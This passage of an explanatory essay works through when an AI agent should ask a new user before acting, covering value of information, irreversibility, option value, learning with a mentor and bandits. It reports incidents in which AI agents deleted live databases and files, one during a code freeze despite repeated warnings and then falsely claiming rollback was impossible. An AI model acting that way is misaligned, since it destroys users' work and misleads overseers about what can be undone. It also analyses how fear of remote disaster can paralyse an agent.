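| Cost of asking | Archive | Ask | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.991 | above 0.991 |
| 2 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.981 | above 0.981 |
| 3 | below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.972 | above 0.972 |
| 5 | below 0.964 | never | above 0.964 |

If a question costs 2, as assumed so far, the agent should ask the stranger, for a net gain of 1.6 over archiving. It should still ask after hearing "I need the space", because its belief of 0.978 is just below the threshold of 0.981. If a question costs 5, the agent should never ask, whatever the share of removers, because an answer is worth at most 3.86.

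If asking a question causes a loss of c, the lower threshold is c/B and the upper one is 1 − c/C. The lower threshold determines whether the agent should bother a probable keeper, and it depends on B, how much a remover minds having files archived. The harm from deleting a keeper's files, C, affects only the upper threshold, where the agent is nearly sure it may delete.

This makes the agent's position less difficult than it seemed from the table of utilities. The agent was least able to estimate the −100 for a keeper's loss from deletion. But at a prior of 0.9, a perfect answer is worth 3.6 whether that loss is −100 or −100,000, and asking remains the best act for any figure worse than −12. The agent only has to know that deletion would be fairly bad for a keeper. The burden of the question on the user matters much more, since a rise from 2 to 4 would make archiving the better choice. Researchers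 need experiments to measure how large that burden really is.

A safe alternative lowers the value of asking. A question can't be worth more than 4 here, however terrible a wrong deletion would be, because archiving avoids that disaster and leaves a remover 4 worse off and a keeper no worse off. If the agent can't archive and must either delete the files or leave them alone, a perfect answer at a prior of 0.9 is worth 9, so the agent should ask even if asking loses 5. High stakes are therefore a weaker reason to ask than they seem, unless every useful act is dangerous.

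### Answers that may be wrong

Real users misread questions, click too fast or change their minds. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are wrong, for removers and keepers alike. At a prior of 0.9, the four possible combinations are:

- a remover says "delete" (85.5 per cent) and gets 10
- a remover says "keep" (4.5 per cent) and gets 6
- a keeper says "keep" (9.5 per cent) and gets 8
- a keeper says "delete" (0.5 per cent) and gets −100

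Asking now has an expected utility of 9.08 before its cost, compared with 6.2 for archiving at once. The question is therefore worth 2.88, 0.72 less than if the answer were perfect. Three quarters of that reduction comes from the one user in two hundred who wanted the files kept but approved their deletion. The agent should still ask at a cost of 2, but the net gain from asking has fallen from 1.6 to 0.88.

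Each further percentage point of error reduces the question's value by another 0.144. At an error rate of about 11 per cent, the value no longer exceeds the 2 deducted for asking. At 25 per cent the value is zero, because a "delete" reply then raises the odds only from 9:1 to 27:1, the threshold at which the agent is indifferent between deleting and archiving. Above 25 per cent, a rational agent would archive whatever the user replied.

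An imperfect answer can't be worth more than a perfect answer to the same question, as *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* also states. So if the benefit of perfect information about the user's type is smaller than the burden of asking any question, an agent can skip composing questions and estimating how reliable the answers would be.

The model assigns the same penalty to every question, an assumption that Dong and colleagues also make and call a first-order approximation. Most people would find a fourth question in a row more annoying than the first. The model also leaves out corrections made after the agent acts, which make questions less valuable than they appear here.

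### Why free information cannot hurt

At an error rate of 25 per cent the question was worth nothing, but its value could not have been negative, because a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by getting free information before acting. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Ramsey's notes also covered unreliable answers, since he considered evidence that changes the probability of a claim without settling it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

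Suppose that archiving is the best act before the question. The agent could ask, ignore the reply and archive anyway, and since the question is free, this plan has the same expected utility as archiving at once. A rational agent that asks does at least as well, because it picks the best act given the answer it receives. Its expected utility rises if at least one possible answer would lead it to something better than archiving, and otherwise stays the same. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sums up the mathematics by noting that the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average.

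Skyrms makes the same point with a graph of the best act's expected utility against the probability that the user is a remover. For the folder, the graph falls from 8 at a probability of 0 to about 6.07 at the threshold, then climbs steeply to 10 at a probability of 1. If the agent will get a perfect answer, its expected utility lies on the straight line joining the two ends, which is above the graph everywhere in between. At a probability of 0.9, the straight line is at 9.8 and the graph is at 6.2, and the difference is the 3.6 already calculated.

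Skyrms notes that the proof holds only if getting the information doesn't change the situation or the available acts. He cites a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tells Abbott he knows it is dry because he lit it to check. An agent with only a second to free some disk space has a similar problem, because the act is no longer available by the time the user replies.

The decision-maker must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that there are good reasons to doubt that it will update this way, and that an agent with such doubts can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. In the folder example, if 30 per cent of answers are wrong but the agent treats every answer as certain, it deletes whenever the user says "delete". Its expected utility falls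 to 5.48, even though asking carried no penalty. A rational agent would have ignored the reply and kept its 6.2. If the gullible agent could foresee its mistake, it would be right not to ask. This matters in practice for agents built on language models, which usually estimate their new beliefs by prompting the model again, with no guarantee that the result obeys Bayes's rule.

Schwarz goes further and says the conclusion is false as usually stated. In one of his counterexamples, a reader can look up the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read the novel or a biography. The information is free, but having it ruins the novel. Formally, looking up the villain both tells the reader who it is and makes it true that the reader knows, and this second change lowers the value of reading the novel. In another, someone has filled two boxes with money according to a prediction of whether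 the decision-maker will look out of the window before choosing.

Users also react to being asked, whatever they answer. A user who reads "Shall I delete these for good?" may start to worry about what else the program might delete. Good's proof deals with a single decision-maker in a world that isn't affected by asking, so its conclusion is most reliable when the agent gets its information by looking through the folder of files.

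### Information that changes nothing

Calculating a question's value requires utilities, which are hard to come by. Many systems therefore choose questions by *expected information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty from an answer, whether or not it would change the act. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a yes-or-no question about something the agent is unsure of will get a "yes" with probability p, and the answers are reliable, the gain in bits is

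−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

*Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) rewards questions using a version of information gain. The reward is greatest when the two possible answers are equally likely and lowest when one of them is certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models trained without such a signal fall back on safe, generic questions that reveal little. Information gain gives the lowest score to questions like "Are you sure?", to which everybody replies yes. An answer that doesn't change the agent's belief can't improve its choice, so a question with no information gain about the user's type has no value.

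The converse fails. Suppose the agent could ask either of these:

- "Are these mostly work files or private ones?" Half of all users would give each answer, and removers and keepers are equally likely to have work files.
- "Shall I delete the files or store them?" Nine in ten would say "delete".

The first question yields 1 bit of information and the second about 0.47. An agent that maximises information gain asks the first, learns something about the user, and then archives the files just as it would have without asking. That question therefore has no value, and asking it costs 2. The second question is worth 3.6, even though it yields less information.

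Entropy doesn't measure how much an error matters, even if the agent counts only uncertainty about the user type. That restriction does handle this example, because the distinction between work and private files isn't part of the type. But suppose there are two archives, half of all users prefer each one, and using the wrong one loses 0.2. The user's preferred archive now affects which act is best, so it is part of the type. Asking about it still yields 1 bit and is worth 0.1, while asking whether to delete or store still yields 0.47 bits and is worth about 3.7.

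For the same reason, the best time to ask depends on which measure is used. Uncertainty about whether the stranger is a remover is greatest at a probability of 0.5, where a perfect answer yields 1 bit and is worth 2 points. A perfect answer is worth the most, 3.86 points, at a probability of 0.964, where it yields only 0.22 bits.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test around this distinction. An agent must make a plan from incomplete records and can question a person who knows the missing facts. Because each task is an optimisation problem, a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. According to the paper, a good agent identifies the few facts that matter to the decision and asks only about those.

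*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) treats information gain and the value of information as two ways to score the belief an agent ends up with. Information gain scores how certain the belief is, and the value of information scores the expected utility of the best act. If the agent doesn't yet know what decisions it will face, information gain is still a reasonable substitute for the value of information. A new user may send hundreds of requests, and whether their files are for work or private could matter to some of those requests. For the single request about the folder, the agent knows the decision, so it can do better by using the value of information.

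### Looking one question ahead

The rule of asking only when a question's expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking is flawed because it evaluates each question as if the agent would have to act straight after the answer. Dong and colleagues make this assumption, which was also built into the medical systems that Heckerman and colleagues studied. Heckerman and colleagues call this kind of analysis *myopic* and point out that it is inconsistent, because the agent repeats the calculation after each answer and may well ask another question.

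The folder example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent can't ask directly whether to delete, but can ask two indirect questions, such as whether the user has opened the files this year and whether they expect to need them again. Each answer points to the user's true type three times in four, and the answers are independent given the type. Asking each question reduces the agent's payoff by only 0.5.

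As before, one such answer can raise the odds from 9:1 to at most 27:1, which is the threshold. Deleting is then no better than archiving, so neither question is worth anything on its own. An agent that looks one question ahead would lose 0.5 by asking either one and gain nothing, so it archives.

If both answers point to deletion, however, the odds are 81 to 1 and the agent should delete. In about 51 per cent of all cases, this happens with a remover, who gains 4. In about 0.6 per cent, it happens with a keeper, who loses 108. The expected gain is 2.025 and the expected loss is 0.675, so the two questions are worth 1.35 before counting the effort of asking. The agent can ask the second question only if the first answer points to deletion, which happens 70 per cent of the time. This reduces the expected effort to 0.85, so asking beats archiving by 0.5 on average.

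Krause and Guestrin prove the general point with an example of the same design. An agent can label something as one of two equally likely kinds, earning 1 if right and losing 3 if wrong, or decline for 0. One observation that is right three times in four is worth nothing, but two together are worth 3/8. They explain that an agent may need several observations to "convince" itself to change its action.

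*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which studies how to combine the reports of several experts, contains an even starker case. It amounts to giving two people one coin toss each and asking whether the tosses differ. Knowing one toss leaves the chances even, but knowing both gives the answer. The paper calls such pieces of information complements. Substitutes are the opposite, as when a second expert has nothing to add to the first. Two reliable ways of asking the stranger whether to delete the files would each be worth 3.6 alone, and still 3.6 together. Adding up the values of separate questions can therefore underestimate or overestimate what they are worth together.

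Evaluating whole sequences of questions would solve this problem, but there are too many of them. Ten questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders, even before considering the answers. Krause and Guestrin found an efficient exact method for chains, in which each unknown depends directly only on its neighbours, like hourly temperatures from a single sensor. They also proved that the problem becomes intractable for structures only slightly more complicated than chains. Even calculating the value of one given set of answers is, in general, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This is true even for the simple structure in the folder example, where answers are independent once the type is fixed.

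If each extra observation helped less than the one before, choosing the best single observation at each step would achieve at least about 63 per cent of the optimal value. Krause and Guestrin's labelling example shows that the value of information doesn't always diminish this way, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise. If any single question is worth more than it costs, the agent asks the best one. If none is, it ranks the questions by their net value and works out the joint value of the first two, then the first three, and so on. As soon as one of these groups is worth its total cost, the agent asks the first question in the ranking and starts again. With the two indirect questions, the pair is worth 1.35 and costs at most 1, so the agent asks. The method can still miss a good combination whose members are far apart in the ranking, but it needs to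 examine only ten groups for ten questions. For large groups, the method replaces the long sum over all possible answers with an approximation based on the normal distribution.

It is less clear how often looking only one question ahead does real harm. Heckerman and colleagues found little research on it. In a 1968 study, Gorry reported that it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Kalagnanam and Henrion showed theoretically that it is optimal when utility is linear and the relationship between hypotheses and evidence is deterministic. Asking a direct question of a user who knows what they want comes close to that case. The risk is greater when the agent relies on weak hints and gives up because none of them alone would justify a deletion.

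## When a wrong act cannot be undone

The agent can still delete a folder after archiving it, but it cannot undo a deletion. The table of utilities omits this difference because it gives each act a single final value for each type of user. The difference matters once the user can object to an act or the agent can learn something after acting.

### The cost of getting back

The −100 for deleting a keeper's files assumes that nobody can bring them back. Suppose instead that a backup exists, and that restoring the files costs the keeper r points in time and trouble. After a wrong deletion the keeper restores them and ends up with 8 − r. At the prior of 0.9, deleting at once then has an expected utility of

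0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (8 − r) = 9.8 − 0.1r

If r is 5, deleting is worth 9.3 and asking first is worth 7.8. The two tie at r = 20, and at r = 36 deleting is no better than archiving. At r = 108, deleting is again worth −100 to the keeper, because restoring the files is as bad as losing them.

How reversible an act is depends on how hard it is to restore what was there before. An act is *irreversible* if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would involve a loss close to the damage itself.

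A large loss is not always permanent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent wiped the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting company then restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Deleting the only copy of an old screenshot, by contrast, is permanent but hardly matters. If no further decisions follow, only the size of the loss matters. Permanence also matters when an act rules out a later choice, or when an agent takes the same small risk many times.

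Whether an act can be undone often depends on things the command doesn't show. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. The professor recovered the files through Dropbox, but without such a service the loss could have been permanent. An agent can check for a backup, or make one, before it deletes anything, without needing the user's attention.

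### What waiting is worth

Economists studied this problem in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Henry in the same year showed that keeping an option open has extra value if the decision-maker will learn more before choosing again. Economists call this *quasi-option value*. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions.

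Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the idea with two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open in the second period. The planner knows the benefits for the first period, B₁, but not those for the second, B₂. Writing E for an expected value, the totals are

- develop now: B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop)]
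- preserve now and learn nothing: B₁(preserve) + the larger of E[B₂(preserve)] and E[B₂(develop)]
- preserve now and learn before choosing again: B₁(preserve) + E[the larger of B₂(preserve) and B₂(develop)]

The quasi-option value is the third total minus the second. It can't be negative, because free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker. New information adds nothing to the first total, because the planner has no choice left to make. The result doesn't depend on the planner being risk-averse.

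In the folder example, 99 in 100 users of the programmers' tool are removers, and deleting at once is worth 8.9. The user is offline, so the agent can't ask. But by tomorrow it will learn what this user wants without any penalty, perhaps from a project note about which files to keep. Keeping the files for an extra day makes the outcome worth 0.5 less to a remover.

| Plan | Remover (99 in 100) | Keeper (1 in 100) | Expected utility |
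|---|---|---|---|
| Delete today | 10 | −100 | 8.90 |
| Archive today, delete tomorrow without news | 9.5 | −100 | 8.41 |
| Archive today, act on the news tomorrow | 9.5 | 8 | 9.49 |

An agent that ignores the coming news values deleting at 8.90 and archiving at 8.41, so it deletes. Taking the news into account adds a quasi-option value of 1.08 to archiving, because one item in a hundred is a keeper and waiting saves 108 points on each keeper. This is more than the roughly 0.5 points that waiting loses, so the agent should archive.

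The advantage of waiting depends on how likely the news is to arrive. If the agent deletes tomorrow when no news comes, the quasi-option value falls in proportion to that probability, and waiting stops being worthwhile when the probability is below about 46 per cent. If the agent will never learn more, it should delete today, even though the deletion cannot be undone.

Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example of a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might yield a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who overlooked the chance to learn would develop for any immediate advantage,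 however small. Even with the quasi-option value included, a large enough immediate benefit can justify an irreversible act.

Quasi-option value is close to the value of information, but not the same. In the folder example, tomorrow's news raises the best available expected utility from 8.90 to 9.49, so its value of information is about 0.59. The quasi-option value is larger, at 1.08, because it assumes that the agent archives today whether or not news is coming. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) adds that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop part of the land. An agent can likewise delete a folder's temporary files today and archive the rest.

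Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the first decision doesn't affect what the planner learns, since botanists can study a wild plant without anyone developing its habitat. But an agent can learn about a new user by acting.

### An act that does the work of a question

Suppose the agent archives the folder and invites a correction. A remover replies "no, delete them", at a cost of 1, and a keeper says nothing. Archiving first then has an expected utility of

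0.9 × (10 − 1) + 0.1 × 8 = 8.9

compared with 7.8 for asking first.

Removers account for 0.9 of the 1.1-point difference, because correcting the agent loses fewer points than answering a question. Keepers account for the other 0.2, because they avoid the exchange altogether. A correction may well be less trouble than an answer, since the user can send it at any time and nothing waits for it. Even if a correction lost the same 2 points as an answer, archiving first would be worth 8.0, still more than asking. Asking becomes better only when a correction loses more than about 2.2 points.

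Without corrections, asking was the best choice when the probability that the user was a remover was between 0.5 and 0.981. When corrections are possible at a penalty of 1, asking first is never best. The agent should delete at once if the probability is above about 0.991, and otherwise archive and invite a reply. A reversible act gives most of the protection of a question and gets some of the work done.

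The calculation assumes that users read the agent's message. Removers who don't are left with archived files, worth 6. If fewer than 59 per cent of removers respond, archiving first is worth less than asking. The loss is modest, because an archive does little harm to a remover who never responds.

Other reversible acts rely on the keeper to undo them. The bin that empties itself after thirty days was worth 8 to a remover and 5 to a keeper who fetched the files back, but a keeper who misses the deadline gets −100. If one keeper in seven misses it, the bin is worth only 6.2 on average, the same as archiving with no chance of correction. When an agent relies on users to object, it should make sure that the less harmful result follows if they say nothing.

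Users must also be able to judge the result. "I have cleared the folder" is true of both archiving and deletion, and the folder looks empty after either. A user who wanted private files destroyed may wrongly assume that they are gone. The agent therefore has to report whether it archived or deleted the files, just as a useful question has to distinguish the user types. Some results are hard to judge even with a clear report. If an agent removes duplicate photographs, the owner may not notice for years that it kept the smaller copy of each. The owner's silence is then weak evidence of approval, and the agent would have learned more by asking beforehand which copies to keep.

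A correction can also be mistaken, and a deletion that follows one is as final as a deletion that follows a careless answer. If one keeper in twenty misreads the report and replies "delete them", the expected utility of archiving first falls by about 0.55.

Finally, the undo may be partial. Suppose an agent deletes at once and relies on a backup, and restoring the files takes 5 points from a keeper. With a complete backup, this plan is worth 9.3. If the backup is missing a quarter of the files, and the keeper loses a quarter of the 108 points at stake, the plan is worth 6.6, less than asking. The proportional loss is a guess, since the missing quarter might include the thesis. Restoring the files also doesn't bring back a user who has left for good. Sent messages are harder to undo than deletions, because an apology doesn't make the recipient forget an email.

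In longer tasks, the agent can do the reversible work first, then ask before the step it can't undo.

### Many small chances of disaster

An agent making a single decision can weigh a rare loss against a common gain. This is harder when it makes thousands of decisions and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. If each act has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through a thousand acts without one is about 37 per cent (0.999^1000).

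Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a theory on this multiplication. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including medical errors and vehicle crashes. At each step the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do in that situation. The payoff μ of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before. Over T steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is

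μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's demonstrations. Its regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. This differs from the regret used so far because the agent is compared with a person who may make mistakes.

As T grows, a good algorithm's total regret must approach zero, and so must the fraction of steps on which it asks. Most theories of learning require only that the average regret per step approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard, unless one of the mistakes was irreparable.

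Plaut and colleagues first prove that no algorithm can meet both requirements in general. If the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

Their proof constructs a problem that is hard to learn. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two acts. The proof divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one act is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Which act is safe varies from section to section without any pattern, so a demonstration in one section gives no information about the others.

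With 10,000 sections, a million steps and the steepest risk that the proof needs, a wrong act has on average a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks 100 questions learns about at most one section in a hundred. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time, so it makes nearly 500,000 wrong acts. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about four in a million, even though no single act is very dangerous and the mentor could have told it what to do at any point.

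### When a limited number of questions is enough

The construction already includes one assumption that helps the agent, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the mentor's act was right in one situation, using it in a similar situation is almost as good as asking again. Formally, the difference in payoff is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations:

|μ(x, mentor's act for x) − μ(x, mentor's act for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

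If a user has told the agent to delete last month's installation files, it is probably safe to delete this month's too. The instruction is much weaker evidence about what to do with a folder of tax returns. Local generalization limits the harm a mistake can do in familiar situations, but the negative result shows that it isn't enough.

The further assumption is that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class has a policy to match every possible pattern of right answers. For example, policies of the form "delete files older than a certain age" can match either answer for a single file, but for two files of different ages, no such policy deletes the newer and keeps the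 older. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and each demonstration rules out many candidate policies. In the worst-case construction, the VC dimension has no fixed limit, because the number of unrelated sections grows with T.

If the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm meets both requirements. It also does so when a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, even if an adversary picks each situation. The algorithm has two parts:

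1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Now and then it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the demonstration. On other steps it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Before following that policy, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor demonstrated the same act. If it finds none, it asks.

The weights keep mistakes infrequent and the similarity check keeps each one small, so total regret goes to zero as T grows. The agent doesn't need to know the payoffs or the constant L, but it must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

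An agent could score perfectly in this model without accomplishing anything, because the payoffs depend only on avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets each act affect later situations. The agent can't return to some situations once it has left them, and nobody resets it to its starting point.

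The difficulty appears in a choice called "Heaven or Hell", where one act leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice. Some earlier theories avoid the problem by comparing the agent with a good policy only in the situations where the agent ends up. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success, because a good policy would do no better there. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor that runs separately from the same start, so an agent in Hell has almost the largest possible regret if the mentor went to Heaven.

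Plaut and colleagues prove, under much the same assumptions about similarity and learnability, that the agent's average regret per step and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero. Their proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe on all the problems in their earlier model also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The number of questions can still be very large. Ignoring constant factors, Plaut and colleagues' limit for situations described by n features is T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 534,000 with ten, which is more than half the steps. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and relies on a perfect measure of similarity, which nobody has.

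### Why a new user is not a mentor

The theory's most useful lesson for an agent with a new user is to focus its questions on unfamiliar cases where a mistake would be permanent. A confident guess deserves less trust in an unfamiliar situation than in a familiar one. The agent should also tolerate less risk per act the more acts it expects to perform. A one in a thousand risk of wrongly deleting a folder may look small for one user, but across a million users it would mean about a thousand wrong deletions.

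For such an operator, adding up the losses is usually more realistic than multiplying the chances, because destroying one keeper's files doesn't end the service for everyone else. The 2024 paper proves the same kind of guarantee for sums, and its successor describes that guarantee as a limit on total irreversible damage.

The guarantees don't carry over as well. They apply as the number of steps grows without limit, but a new user may send one request and never return. They also limit how often the agent asks without accounting for the effort or patience each question takes. If the agent needs hundreds of answers before it can act without help, the user will probably give up first.

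Local generalization fails across users the agent doesn't know. A remover and a keeper can send the same four words about identical folders. If the agent sees only the message and the folder, the distance between the two situations is zero, yet the act that suits the remover leaves the keeper 108 points worse off than archiving would. The agent can't treat one user's answer as a demonstration for the next unless its description of the situation includes the user type, which it doesn't know. The theory fits better when one person supervises the agent for a long time, or when an operator's expert makes the decisions for all users.

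A user is also an imperfect mentor. The theory requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy, but people change their minds and answer carelessly when they are busy. Even users who know what they want may not understand what a command will do. Someone who approves "remove unused volumes" may not realize that their photographs are on one. Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who makes mistakes, but the agent then learns to do only about as well as that mentor. If the user would have approved the fatal command, an agent that runs it has no regret under their definition. For high-stakes uses, they recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists it may be better not to use the system.

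### A disaster that better guesses would not have prevented

The theorems also assume that the agent does what the mentor demonstrates. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit violated that assumption. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application when it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that it did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

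According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent later wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but by SaaStr's account the project had been under way for nine days. The agent's description of its own motives, which included panic, is no more reliable than that claim.

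Lemkin had told the agent what he wanted, repeatedly and unambiguously, and the agent ignored him. Ignorance of the user didn't cause this loss, so a better prior or another clarifying question would not have prevented it.

The agent also misjudged how hard the deletion would be to undo. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. An agent that uses an estimate of this difficulty, r, needs to check it against the actual backup system, because it may overestimate or underestimate what it can undo.

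Replit responded mostly by changing what the agent could do. It separated the databases used for development from those holding live data, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation protects live data even if the agent misreads or ignores an instruction. SaaStr points out that the planning mode wouldn't enforce a freeze on changes while the agent is working.

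### Whether fear of disaster stops all action

Even a tiny chance of a bad enough loss can outweigh every ordinary benefit. Suppose archiving has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a fault that loses the user a million points. That lowers the expected utility of archiving with an invitation to correct by 10, from 8.9 to −1.1, so leaving the folder alone, at 0, looks better. People can imagine a disaster like this for almost any act, so an agent that takes them all seriously will almost never act.

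One reply is that doing nothing has risks too. A full disk may stop a backup that the user will later need. If leaving the folder alone also has a one in 100,000 chance of losing a million points, its expected utility is −10, and archiving is again better by 8.9. The OECD similarly points out that in public policy the costs of a precaution can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. An agent should therefore count a remote disaster against an act only to the extent that the act makes it more likely than the alternatives do.

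This reply works when the risks are roughly equal, but the agent often can't tell whether they are. If the chance of the fault is one in a million instead of one in 100,000, archiving is worth 7.9, which is clearly better than doing nothing. The choice depends on which probability is right, and no agent can tell them apart after a few minutes on a user's computer.

Designers could let the agent work by telling it to ignore any risk below some cut-off, but this is unsafe if the cut-off applies to each act separately, because small risks add up. An agent that ignores every risk below one in a thousand can still have a 63 per cent chance of disaster over a thousand acts. Limiting the total risk across all acts and users avoids this, but someone must estimate how many acts there will be.

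Plaut and colleagues address this by comparing the agent with a mentor instead of with perfect safety. The mentor also takes small risks, and an agent that takes the same ones has no regret. Their later model rewards useful work, so an agent that does nothing while the mentor gets things done falls behind. In "Heaven or Hell", an untried act might be wonderful or ruinous. With a mentor's help, the agent no longer has to choose between risking the act and avoiding it out of fear.

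An agent also loses little by being cautious if it can limit its caution to irreversible steps. An agent that deletes a stranger's files only after the stranger has seen them archived and asked for deletion still gives a remover 9 points instead of 10. The objection that caution paralyzes an agent is strongest where every useful act is permanent and there is nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest that an agent might instead learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person takes more care with food after a serious case of food poisoning.

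## Learning about a new user by acting

An agent can learn a little about its user by archiving a folder and waiting for a reply. If the user keeps sending requests, the agent can keep learning this way and may never need to ask anything. But the user bears the consequences of every act the agent learns from, and may leave before the agent can use what it has learned.

### Regret added up

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns how good each one is only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among slot machines faces the same problem. Here, the agent's reward is a number that scores the user's reaction. The agent never sees how the user would have reacted to the options it didn't choose, so it has to divide its acts between trying uncertain options and using the one that has done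 best so far.

The usual measure of success is *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall over T requests:

regret(T) = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option for this user, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards of the options the agent chose. With k options, the best algorithms keep this total to √(kT) in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. The regret per request is then about √(k/T), which shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows.

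That guarantee is of little use for a new user. With 19 options and 4,000 requests, √(k/T) is about 0.07. With five requests it is 1.9, even though the agent can't lose more than 1 per request if the user simply likes or dislikes each result. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard algorithm, tries every option once before it favours any of them, so this user would have to send 19 requests before the agent began to use what it had learned. In *Latent Order Bandits*, Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026) ran a test of this size with film genres as the options. They deliberately chose far more rounds than a real service could expect, and note that some users interact with a service only a handful of times.

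Companies that use bandits have run into the same problem. According to *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), a new algorithm that tests better in the long run can still cause a drastic drop early on, before it has sorted out the worst items. The paper's remedy is to leave the top few search results to the old method and experiment only further down the list. An agent could similarly handle the important files in its usual way and try new methods on the rest.

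Reactions can also come late. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal is a listener's engagement over 60 days. The algorithm predicts that engagement from the first days of listening, so that it can learn before the full results arrive. The paper covers new shows rather than new users, but an agent that tidies files faces a similar delay when the owner is slow to notice a mistake.

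### Placing a newcomer among earlier users

An agent can learn about a new user much faster if it already has records of earlier users. In a *latent bandit*, the agent starts with a small number of user types and the average reward of every act for each type, both learned from those records. It only has to work out which type the new user belongs to, so each reaction helps it predict the rewards of all the acts, including those it hasn't tried.

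Maillard and Mannor (2014), in *Latent Bandits*, give an example with three acts and two types. To put it in terms of files, suppose an agent regularly sorts a user's documents and can do so by date, by file format or by project. With their figures, the probabilities that the user approves are:

| | Project person | Date person |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by date | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sort by format | 0.6 | 0.1 |
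| Sort by project | 0.8 | 0.5 |

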